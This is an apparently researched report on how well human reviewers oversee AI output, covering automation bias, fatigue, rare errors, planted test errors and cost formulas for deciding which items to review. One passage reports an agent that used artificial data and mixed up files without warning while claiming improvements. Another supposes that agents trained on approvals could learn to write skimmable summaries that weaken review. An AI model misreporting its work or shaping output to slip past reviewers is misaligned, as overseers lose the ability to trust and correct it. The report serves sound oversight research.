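In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second. Neither figure differed significantly from the AI's 90%, so a well-planned workflow may remove most of the loss. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies that also suggests workflow matters. Teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other.

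There is still little evidence on this. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, of which only two measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. The pooled estimate is that clinicians with AI are 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians alone, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether AI helps or hurts.

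### Programmers on tasks the AI could not do

In programming, people have greatly improved on what the AI could do alone, at least on tasks that researchers designed for the purpose. In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), 45 computer science students and recent graduates each attempted four tasks, two with the coding agent GitHub Copilot and two without AI. They had an hour per task, and hidden tests checked the result. The researchers also ran the agent alone on 450 tasks of the same kind.

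| Who did the task | Passed every test |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 of 450 (0.7%) |
| AI, with a researcher fixing only technical breakdowns | 13 of 450 (2.9%) |
| Programmers alone | 17 of 90 (18.9%) |
| Programmers with AI | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |

The second row separates two things a person might do for an agent: restart it when it gets stuck, and apply their own understanding of the task. Restarting helped very little, so the programmers must have contributed mostly through their understanding. Working together helped most on the hardest tasks, where programmers alone passed 6.7% and programmers with AI passed 23.3%. The AI also helped the programmers, and about half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it proposed.

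However, a low AI score was a condition for including the tasks. Luo and colleagues accepted a task design only if a standard agent solved at most 5% of the trial versions and other leading models at most 10%. They made the tasks hard for AI with vague requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code and business rules. The experiment therefore shows that people can supply what an AI lacks, but not how often they would need to in a normal pipeline. The models also date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later agents to solve some of the tasks alone.

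### Why some teams gain and others lose

One experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis comes close to isolating the effect of whether people or the AI are better at the task. The researchers changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

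Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. Those judging hotel reviews were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the break-even formula. When the AI is 73% accurate, a reviewer's catch rate has to be at least 2.7 times the new-error rate, which someone who overrules the AI at random won't achieve.

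A person and an AI can still do better together than the AI alone when the AI is the more accurate of the two. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 71%. People who could chat with GPT-4o did better than either, although the pattern in the meta-analyses suggested they would do worse than GPT-4o alone. Chatting with it improved people's results even on questions it could not solve alone.

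Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to data from 1,621 people who saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not ask it anything. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people without AI. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whose answer to choose. Checkpoints that offer the reviewer a verdict, a short justification and an "approve" button may have the same problem. A reviewer who can ask the AI how it reached its verdict may do better. The two sets of data also differ in their tasks, people and models, so conversation may not be the only reason the results differ.

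In the reanalysis, people who did well alone also tended to do well with AI, but the correlation was at most 0.64. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked better with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. An insurer that picks its best claims handlers as reviewers may therefore overlook others who would be better at reviewing the AI's work.

When people choose between their own answer and the AI's, they can improve on the AI only where it is wrong and they are right, however skilled they are at choosing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that 8.9% of items across a varied set of tasks met this condition. Always choosing correctly between the two answers could therefore have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but simply combining the human and AI judgments gained 0.4.

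When doctors and models make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy even if no one can tell which answer is right. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* describes an experiment that statistically pooled diagnoses from doctors and language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of doctors or models alone. Pooling avoids the problem of the stubborn clinician because no single doctor or model decides the final answer, but it requires at least one doctor to diagnose every case from scratch.

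People are most likely to make different errors from the AI when they have different information. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study of developers in which the main barrier to using an agent well was that it lacked their tacit knowledge, meaning what they knew about the project but had never written down. Similarly, a claims handler has an advantage over the AI if they know that the garage on the invoice closed last year or can phone the customer, but not if they only read the same file. Letting reviewers make phone calls might therefore improve a checkpoint more than giving them another ten minutes with the file.

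### How the choice of score changes the result

The same experiment can favour the AI or the person depending on what the researchers count as quality. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe for a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

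The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. In a second task, everyone had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Once the researchers adjusted for that, those students did worse than the others.

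A company that scores only the finished game would let the agent write the code. If its staff have to maintain the code and find errors in it, the company should also score how well they understand it. This matters particularly for human review, because the students with the agent could inspect and accept or reject each of its edits, and they still knew less about the result. Those who copied the task description into the prompt and accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

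Polished writing can also hide errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that clinicians' documentation improved with AI help, while the rate of factual errors remained at about 26% to 36%. Customers might likewise give an insurer's letter a high rating because it is clear and friendly, even if it contains the wrong amount.

### Weaker evidence from research pipelines

Researchers who build long AI pipelines often say that human judgment was essential to the result. Suwannik (2026) argues this in detail in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*. Suwannik gave Claude Code published algorithms from eleven fields, including image segmentation and bioinformatics, and told it to reproduce each paper's result and then beat it. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven, each within a working day.

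Suwannik moved some experiments to another dataset because the first was too small to be reliable, and questioned whether the agent was trying to beat the right result. The agent also mixed up data files and used artificial data, with no warning that anything might need checking. In Suwannik's view, human intervention improved every experiment in which it occurred.

That may well be right, but the experiments can't establish it. Suwannik chose when to intervene and judged whether it had helped, without running the same algorithms unassisted for comparison. Claude Code reported the improvements, and Suwannik neither audited the code line by line nor ran it independently. In the network security experiment, for example, the reported gain comes from a simplified simulation, because the original software was proprietary. If the agent made a mistake that Suwannik missed, the experiment still counts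 as a success. The incidents are good evidence of the kinds of error a reviewer should look for, but not of how often a reviewer would catch them.

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, a system that searches smartwatch and phone data for signs of illness. One candidate is irregular sleep as a sign of depression. Experts can comment on intermediate findings at set checkpoints, and the system is meant to pause for advice when, for example, a finding contradicts the medical literature.

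Twelve clinicians spent about 25 hours in total reviewing the system's candidates. Their ratings of validity broadly matched the system's confidence levels, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is evidence that the confidence levels are sensible, but only weak evidence about human involvement, because agreement with the system does not show that the clinicians improved its output. No one can yet score the candidates as right or wrong, since they still need testing in new patients.

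The clinicians gave lower ratings for added clinical value and for their confidence in acting on the findings. A sign of depression can be statistically real but of little use to a doctor who already has a questionnaire. If reviewers mostly accept a system's findings as true, it may be better to ask them which ones are useful.

### Whether experiments understate experienced staff

Much of this evidence may not apply to experienced teams. Many participants were students or crowdworkers, who had no knowledge of a particular company or customer to draw on. The clinical cases were tidy summaries built around a single diagnosis, whereas a real patient's records are scattered and incomplete. This gives the AI an advantage it might not have at work.

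Some evidence supports the objection. Bentegeac and his co-authors cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, in which the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on a broad range of well-specified tasks with a clear score, but that people keep measurable advantages in reliability over long tasks and in judging how sure to be. Those advantages have little chance to show in short tests with one right answer.

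Bentegeac and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in how much the AI helped clinicians with more or less experience, although their trial was too small to rule one out. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, fully trained doctors gained as little from the model as those still in training.

Experienced staff often say that their oversight is necessary. Some developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) insisted that a person has to understand the code before it goes into use. They may be right, but the experienced developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. Experts could be just as wrong about whether they improved the output.

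Reviewers may also perform better in experiments than they do at work. The clinicians in the kidney trial saw at most ten cases each and knew that researchers would score their answers. A claims handler who reads 90 letters a day, most of them correct, is unlikely to give each one as much attention as the clinicians gave their cases.

Results on written cases also don't always carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. When about 98% of patients do well without AI, even a large trial has trouble detecting an improvement. The trial had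 no arm in which AI treated patients alone, so it can't show what the clinicians added.

A company can test whether its reviewers improve the output if the pipeline saves both the AI's draft and the version the reviewer released. The reviewer can only have affected quality in the items where the two differ. Suppose a reviewer changes 40 of 1,000 letters. A second expert compares both versions of those 40 without knowing which is which, and finds that the reviewer corrected 25 letters, introduced errors in 10 and made no difference to the other five. The net gain is 15 correct letters, or 1.5% of the total. At four minutes per letter, reviewing all 1,000 took about 67 hours, or nearly four and a half hours for each additional correct letter.

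## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps

A reviewer who corrects only 25 letters in 1,000 may have had few errors to find, or may have missed most of them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, such as mistaking a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

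### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed it to how people divide their attention, with less going to tasks a machine already seems to be handling.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis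 was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors, whose suggestions had no errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy to well below its unaided level.

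Experience only partly protects reviewers from missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
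|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this may be anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone before seeing the AI's answer. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. The radiologists did worse, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the order alone. Even after answering first, the dermatology doctors gave up about a third of their correct answers in these cases.

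In ordinary use the harm can be much smaller. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. This figure depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it could be low even if the pathologists accepted most of its errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without AI help and found no sign that doctors had copied the AI's assessments.

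### Long sessions and throughput targets

Attention also declines with time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report the pointer's occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half-hour. Approval fatigue is a comparable decline in people who answer many similar approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and that people don't easily switch to careful analysis when an unusual request arrives.

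The evidence for AI review is less direct. In the patient-message simulation study, the researchers suggested that the many correct drafts had lowered the doctors' vigilance, but they did not measure this. A company could check for this by comparing the share of errors its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

Throughput targets give reviewers another reason to hurry. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. Some chose to check less because the task didn't seem worth more effort, while others didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. These self-reports don't show how many errors the pressure caused.

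A target can put a careful reviewer at a disadvantage. Suppose 1% of draft letters are wrong and two claims handlers each review for six hours a day.

| | Careful handler | Fast handler |
|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Letters finished per day | 90 | 360 |
| Errors caught per day | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Errors escaped per day | 0.18 | 2.88 |

A manager who counted letters and corrections would prefer the fast handler, who corrects just as many errors and finishes four times as many letters. The insurer would learn of the missed errors only if customers complained, and few would complain about being overpaid. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping volume targets for reviewers and rewarding scrutiny instead. But working at the careful handler's pace would require four times as many staff, so the insurer may have to review fewer letters.

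### Rare errors and more accurate AI

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students decided whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. This was more because the students became readier to answer "cancerous" (a lower criterion, in signal detection theory) than because they got better at telling the cells apart.

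A majority vote doesn't solve this, because reviewers who see the same rare errors tend to be biased in the same direction. Even if three reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, a majority would catch only 21.6%. Stopping a letter whenever any one reviewer objects would catch 65.7%, but it would also stop more correct letters.

The prevalence effect gets worse as AI improves. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who reads 100 letters meets one error on average, and learns from the other 99 to approve. More than a third of such batches contain no errors. To illustrate with invented catch rates, suppose an AI gets 5% of 1,000 letters wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of these errors, so ten wrong letters go out. A better model gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer now rarely finds an error, pays less attention and catches 40%, so twelve go out. The better model would still reduce the number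 of wrong letters sent if the reviewer caught more than half of its errors.

Checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries, treating each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. Under those assumptions, checking every line saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. The AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but this is not direct evidence about people. Telling a human reviewer to be more careful may therefore achieve little if full checking takes more time than it saves.

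### Missing items and wrong items

A reviewer can see a wrong amount on the page and question it. But if a letter leaves out the customer's right to appeal, everything on the page can look fine, and the reviewer has to remember what should be there.

AI reviewers have great difficulty detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked AI judges to compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. They measured how reliably a judge rated a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with 0.5 meaning chance. Judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was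 an omission.

There is much less evidence that people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

In *FlowExtract*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that wrong items are harder for people to catch than missing ones. Their software turns scanned maintenance flowcharts into digital ones. They argue that a wrong arrow looks plausible among the correct ones, while a reviewer can readily fill a gap, so the software should include only the arrows it detects with high confidence and leave the rest to the reviewer.

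In their test, FlowExtract found 54.6% of the connections between boxes, and 85.5% of those it proposed were correct. For a chart with 100 connections, the reviewer would have to add about 45 and find about nine wrong ones among the 64 proposed. The advice seems reasonable for flowcharts, where a missing arrow often leaves a box visibly unconnected, but a missing sentence in a letter leaves no such gap. Gil de Avalle and colleagues have not yet tested the approach with human reviewers. They also rely on research into automation bias, where an "omission error" usually means that a person failed to act because the AI gave no prompt, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. The rate of such errors is weak evidence of how easily people notice a missing item.

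A list of what the output should contain can help reviewers notice omissions. The best ordinary AI judge that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. A judge that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note flagged 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A claims handler could likewise check each letter for the amount, the reason and the appeal deadline. This takes extra time, and even the AI with a list missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions.

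### Loss of skill

Reviewers can recover from fatigue by resting, but lost skill is harder to regain. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what it is doing. They are then least prepared when the system fails and their help is most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in a position paper arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and ask for approval when their work reaches a point that needs it, whatever the user is doing. The user gradually stops following the details and loses practice in the work itself. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would weaken the review further.

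The evidence they cite supports parts of this account. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who wrote essays with a language model had less brain connectivity, but writing an essay is quite different from reviewing an agent's work. Other evidence comes from users' complaints, including one user who found the work "stultifying". Computer science students understood less of their code after using an agent, which also fits the account, but that experiment was short.

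Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, so their claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them is a hypothesis, as is the effect on training. To test the claim about oversight, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and measure what share of errors they catch. Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they are asked to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

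### Fewer and larger decisions

As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes together. This interrupts the user less often, and a programmer who reviews twelve edits at once can see whether they fit together. But the agent may build eleven edits on a mistake in the first, and the user may be tempted to skim a long list of changes. Batching is therefore better suited to work that is easy to undo than to payments or deletions, which need approval before they happen. Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether people catch more errors when they review changes in batches.

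### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. It reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), but it takes more time. If a handler needs 20 minutes to decide a claim from scratch and four to review a draft, deciding first cuts the day's work from 90 claims to 18 at most. Handlers could instead write down only the payment they expect before opening the draft, which would be quicker but might also do less to prevent anchoring.

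Judging first can also lead people to keep their own wrong answers, as the clinicians in the kidney trial often did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it was no better than seeing the AI's opinion first. Judging first is therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong or where accepting its errors would do serious harm.

### Evidence beside each claim

A reviewer who can see the source of a claim doesn't have to go looking for it. The AI in the study by Chanda and colleagues cited medical sources for its answers, and the doctors rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, but what they did depended heavily on the citations:

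| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor changed to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The doctors had some reason to trust the citations. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. But a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer was very persuasive. Every doctor saw citations, so the study can't show how much of this persuasion came from the citations themselves. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may also have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive.

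Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This suggests that showing an insurer's reviewers the relevant invoice line next to the amount would help more than adding a paragraph on why the amount is right. Someone has to build this feature, and reviewers still have to read what it shows.

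Warnings about doubtful answers can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received AI suggestions, half of them with planted errors. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two signals together, so either may account for most of the gain. The traffic light also requires three more models to rate every case.

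### Planting known errors

Planting errors makes errors less rare for the reviewer. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of all the images were known cases, on which users received immediate feedback. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, users missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the known cases were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This is good evidence that planted cases change how readily people flag a case, although the users were labelling images rather than reviewing an AI's work.

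Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the known cases to correct these probabilities, first for each person and then for the average of nine people:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are the values that best fit the known cases. If people consistently give probabilities that are too low, a positive β raises them. When 20% of the known cases were cancerous, the corrected averages missed around 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. A plain vote among nine people missed 28%. Nine reviewers per item is too many for most pipelines, but the method might suit a small number of important decisions.

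Planted errors also let the insurer measure a handler's catch rate. At a 1% error rate, a handler who reads 90 letters a day would need about 22 days to see 20 real errors, and the insurer might never learn which ones the handler missed. If the insurer plants 20 errors, it can count the misses as soon as the handler has reviewed those letters. The estimate is still rough. If the handler catches 14 of the 20, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

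Planted letters take up reviewers' time. If a third of the letters are planted, a handler with time for 90 reviews only 60 real ones. The pipeline must also remove every planted letter before it reaches a customer.

### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. They don't test these measures, but they cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that is relevant to the last. While doing other tasks, participants had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed. They detected few failures at first, but significantly more after doing the monitoring by hand for ten minutes. The experiment tested attention over a few sessions, so it doesn't show how much practice people need to keep a skill for years.

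Rotation takes time because each reviewer has to get used to a new kind of case. Practice without AI takes more. If handlers decide every tenth claim from scratch, and each of those takes 20 minutes instead of four, they finish about 64 claims a day rather than 90. But the insurer learns how well its handlers decide without AI, which it needs to know if they are to take over when the AI fails.

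## Choosing which cases a person should review

Most ways of making reviewers more careful take time, so a team that wants good reviews may have to do fewer of them. It then needs a way to choose which items a person should review.

### A rule for when to review

Take an item that has a probability p of being wrong, and let L be the cost of an error that escapes. The reviewer has a catch rate c and a new-error rate f (the n of the earlier break-even formula). Each review costs h, which covers both effort and delay. If nobody reviews the item, the expected cost is pL. If somebody does, it is p(1 − c)L for errors they miss, plus (1 − p)fL for errors they introduce, plus h. A review is therefore worthwhile when:

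pcL − (1 − p)fL > h

As an invented example, suppose an insurer's pipeline writes 10,000 letters a month, of which 5% are wrong, and each wrong letter costs $100. Handlers who review the letters catch 60% of the wrong ones and introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones. Each review costs $4, which covers four minutes' work at $45 an hour and $1 for the delay. The pipeline also gives each letter a confidence score, and the lowest-scoring fifth of letters contains 80% of the wrong ones.

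| Letters reviewed | Wrong letters sent | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| All 10,000 | 295 | $29,500 | $40,000 | $69,500 |
| The 2,000 with the lowest scores | 276 | $27,600 | $8,000 | $35,600 |

If handlers review every letter, they miss 200 of the 500 wrong ones and spoil 95 correct ones. If they review only the lowest fifth, they miss 160 of the 400 wrong letters in it and spoil 16 correct ones, and the other 100 wrong letters go out unread.

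Reviewing every letter costs almost twice as much as reviewing only the selected ones, and it leaves 19 more errors. Only 100 of the other 8,000 letters (1.25%) are wrong, so handlers who read them would catch 60 errors but introduce 79.

Solving the rule for p gives the break-even probability:

p = (h/L + f) / (c + f) = (0.04 + 0.01) / 0.61 = 8.2%

If reviews were free, the break-even point would be f / (c + f), or about 1.6%. Below that, reviews add more errors than they remove.

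The rule applies to each letter, not to the average of a group. In the lowest fifth, 20% of letters are wrong on average, but the safest of them may have a risk below 8.2% and not be worth reading. The insurer should put the cut-off where the risk reaches 8.2%, even if that isn't a round share of the letters.

### How the cost of an error and the catch rate change the answer

With the review cost and new-error rate unchanged, the break-even probability is:

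| Cost of an error | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100% | 34.4% | 23.1% |
| $100 | 23.8% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| $1,000 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| $10,000 | 5.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

If handlers catch too few errors, reviewing even the riskiest letters can cost more than it saves. If they caught only 20% of errors, reviewing the lowest fifth would bring the total cost to $51,600, more than with no review. Handlers who catch few errors because they rush also cost less per letter, so the insurer should measure catch rate and cost per letter together.

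Raising the cost of an error from $1,000 to $10,000 hardly moves the break-even, because the errors that reviewers introduce become more expensive too. Calculations that assume perfect reviewers leave out this effect. *DATUM* (2026), which tests AI methods for spatial reasoning, compares their expected costs as the cost of an error rises from 1 to 200 times that of a review. It assumes that reviewers leave no errors, so reviewing everything has a constant cost and eventually becomes cheaper than any method that misses some. With real reviewers, that cost would rise as errors became more expensive.

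### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the errors reviewers introduce are as bad as those they catch. This assumption matters most when errors are rare but disastrous. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $1 million, such as wrongly refusing a claim for a destroyed factory. Catching 60% of these errors is worth $60 per letter. But the formula also subtracts about $10,000 per letter for the 1% chance that the handler introduces an equally disastrous error, so review doesn't seem worthwhile.

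A handler is much more likely to introduce a small mistake. Using separate costs for caught errors (L₁) and new errors (L₂) solves this problem:

pcL₁ − (1 − p)fL₂ > h

If a new error costs $100, a review is worth $60 − $1 − $4 = $55, so a person should read every letter of this kind.

That answer still depends on the guess of one in 10,000. If the true rate is one in a million, catching the errors is worth only 60 cents per letter. A confidence score can't reliably distinguish such small probabilities. An average cost is also little help to a company that could not survive the loss. For errors like these, a fixed rule is safer, such as sending every refusal above $100,000 to a person whatever its score.

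A less risky item can also be the better one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether the reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm it would do and how long the review takes. Suppose one claim has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the photographs are missing, so a handler would catch only 10% of such errors. Another has a 15% chance, but the handler can compare it with an invoice and would catch 90%. With the costs above, reviewing the first loses $1.70 and reviewing the second gains $8.65. If handlers have too little time for every review that passes the rule, they should start with those that gain the most per minute.

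Finally, c and f may change once reviewers see only doubtful items. Errors are more common in this queue, which should help reviewers notice them, but items that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. The insurer should therefore measure both rates in the queue. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they change its correct outputs, along with review time and the share of cases they can't resolve.

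### Where confidence scores come from

To apply the rule, a pipeline needs an estimate of p for each item. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text (a "token") given the text before it, but this is not the probability that the whole answer is right, so a confidence score has to come from another source.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several ways to produce a confidence score. A small open model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, a dataset in which a supplied passage contains the answer. The model got 81% right. The paper also tested the scores on six unfamiliar datasets, where the model got 65% right.

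| Score | Ranking quality | Share automated at 95% accuracy | Same, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence with the answer | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| The model judges its answer in a second call | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Predictor trained on the text of graded answers (best of three) | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
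| Predictor trained on the model's internal state | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |

Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column gives the share of answers that could skip review if 95% of the unreviewed answers had to be right.

The best predictor is a simple formula with 2,305 parameters that uses the numbers inside the model after the model has written its answer. The developer needs access to those numbers, which companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide. Both kinds of predictor also need training data. Alves and Vermeersch had about 75,000 graded answers. An insurer would need a large set of old claims for which it knows the right decision.

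Token probabilities take less computation to use, but their usefulness depends on which tokens are averaged. When Alves and Vermeersch included the formatting and the longer explanation, ranking quality fell from 0.80 to 0.64. A claims pipeline might therefore do better to score the payment amount than the whole letter. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This takes several times more computation, and Alves and Vermeersch did not include it.

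Larger models may judge their own answers better than this small one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking them to state the probability that each answer was right. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. But five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. A team should therefore test its own model's stated confidence on its own kind of task.

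### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% should be correct. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee that a score can separate right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, the model's stated confidence was on average only seven points away from its actual accuracy, but it could not be used to automate anything because it took only eight different values across 10,705 answers and was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. Since 81% of the answers were correct, a score of 81% for every answer would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to review.

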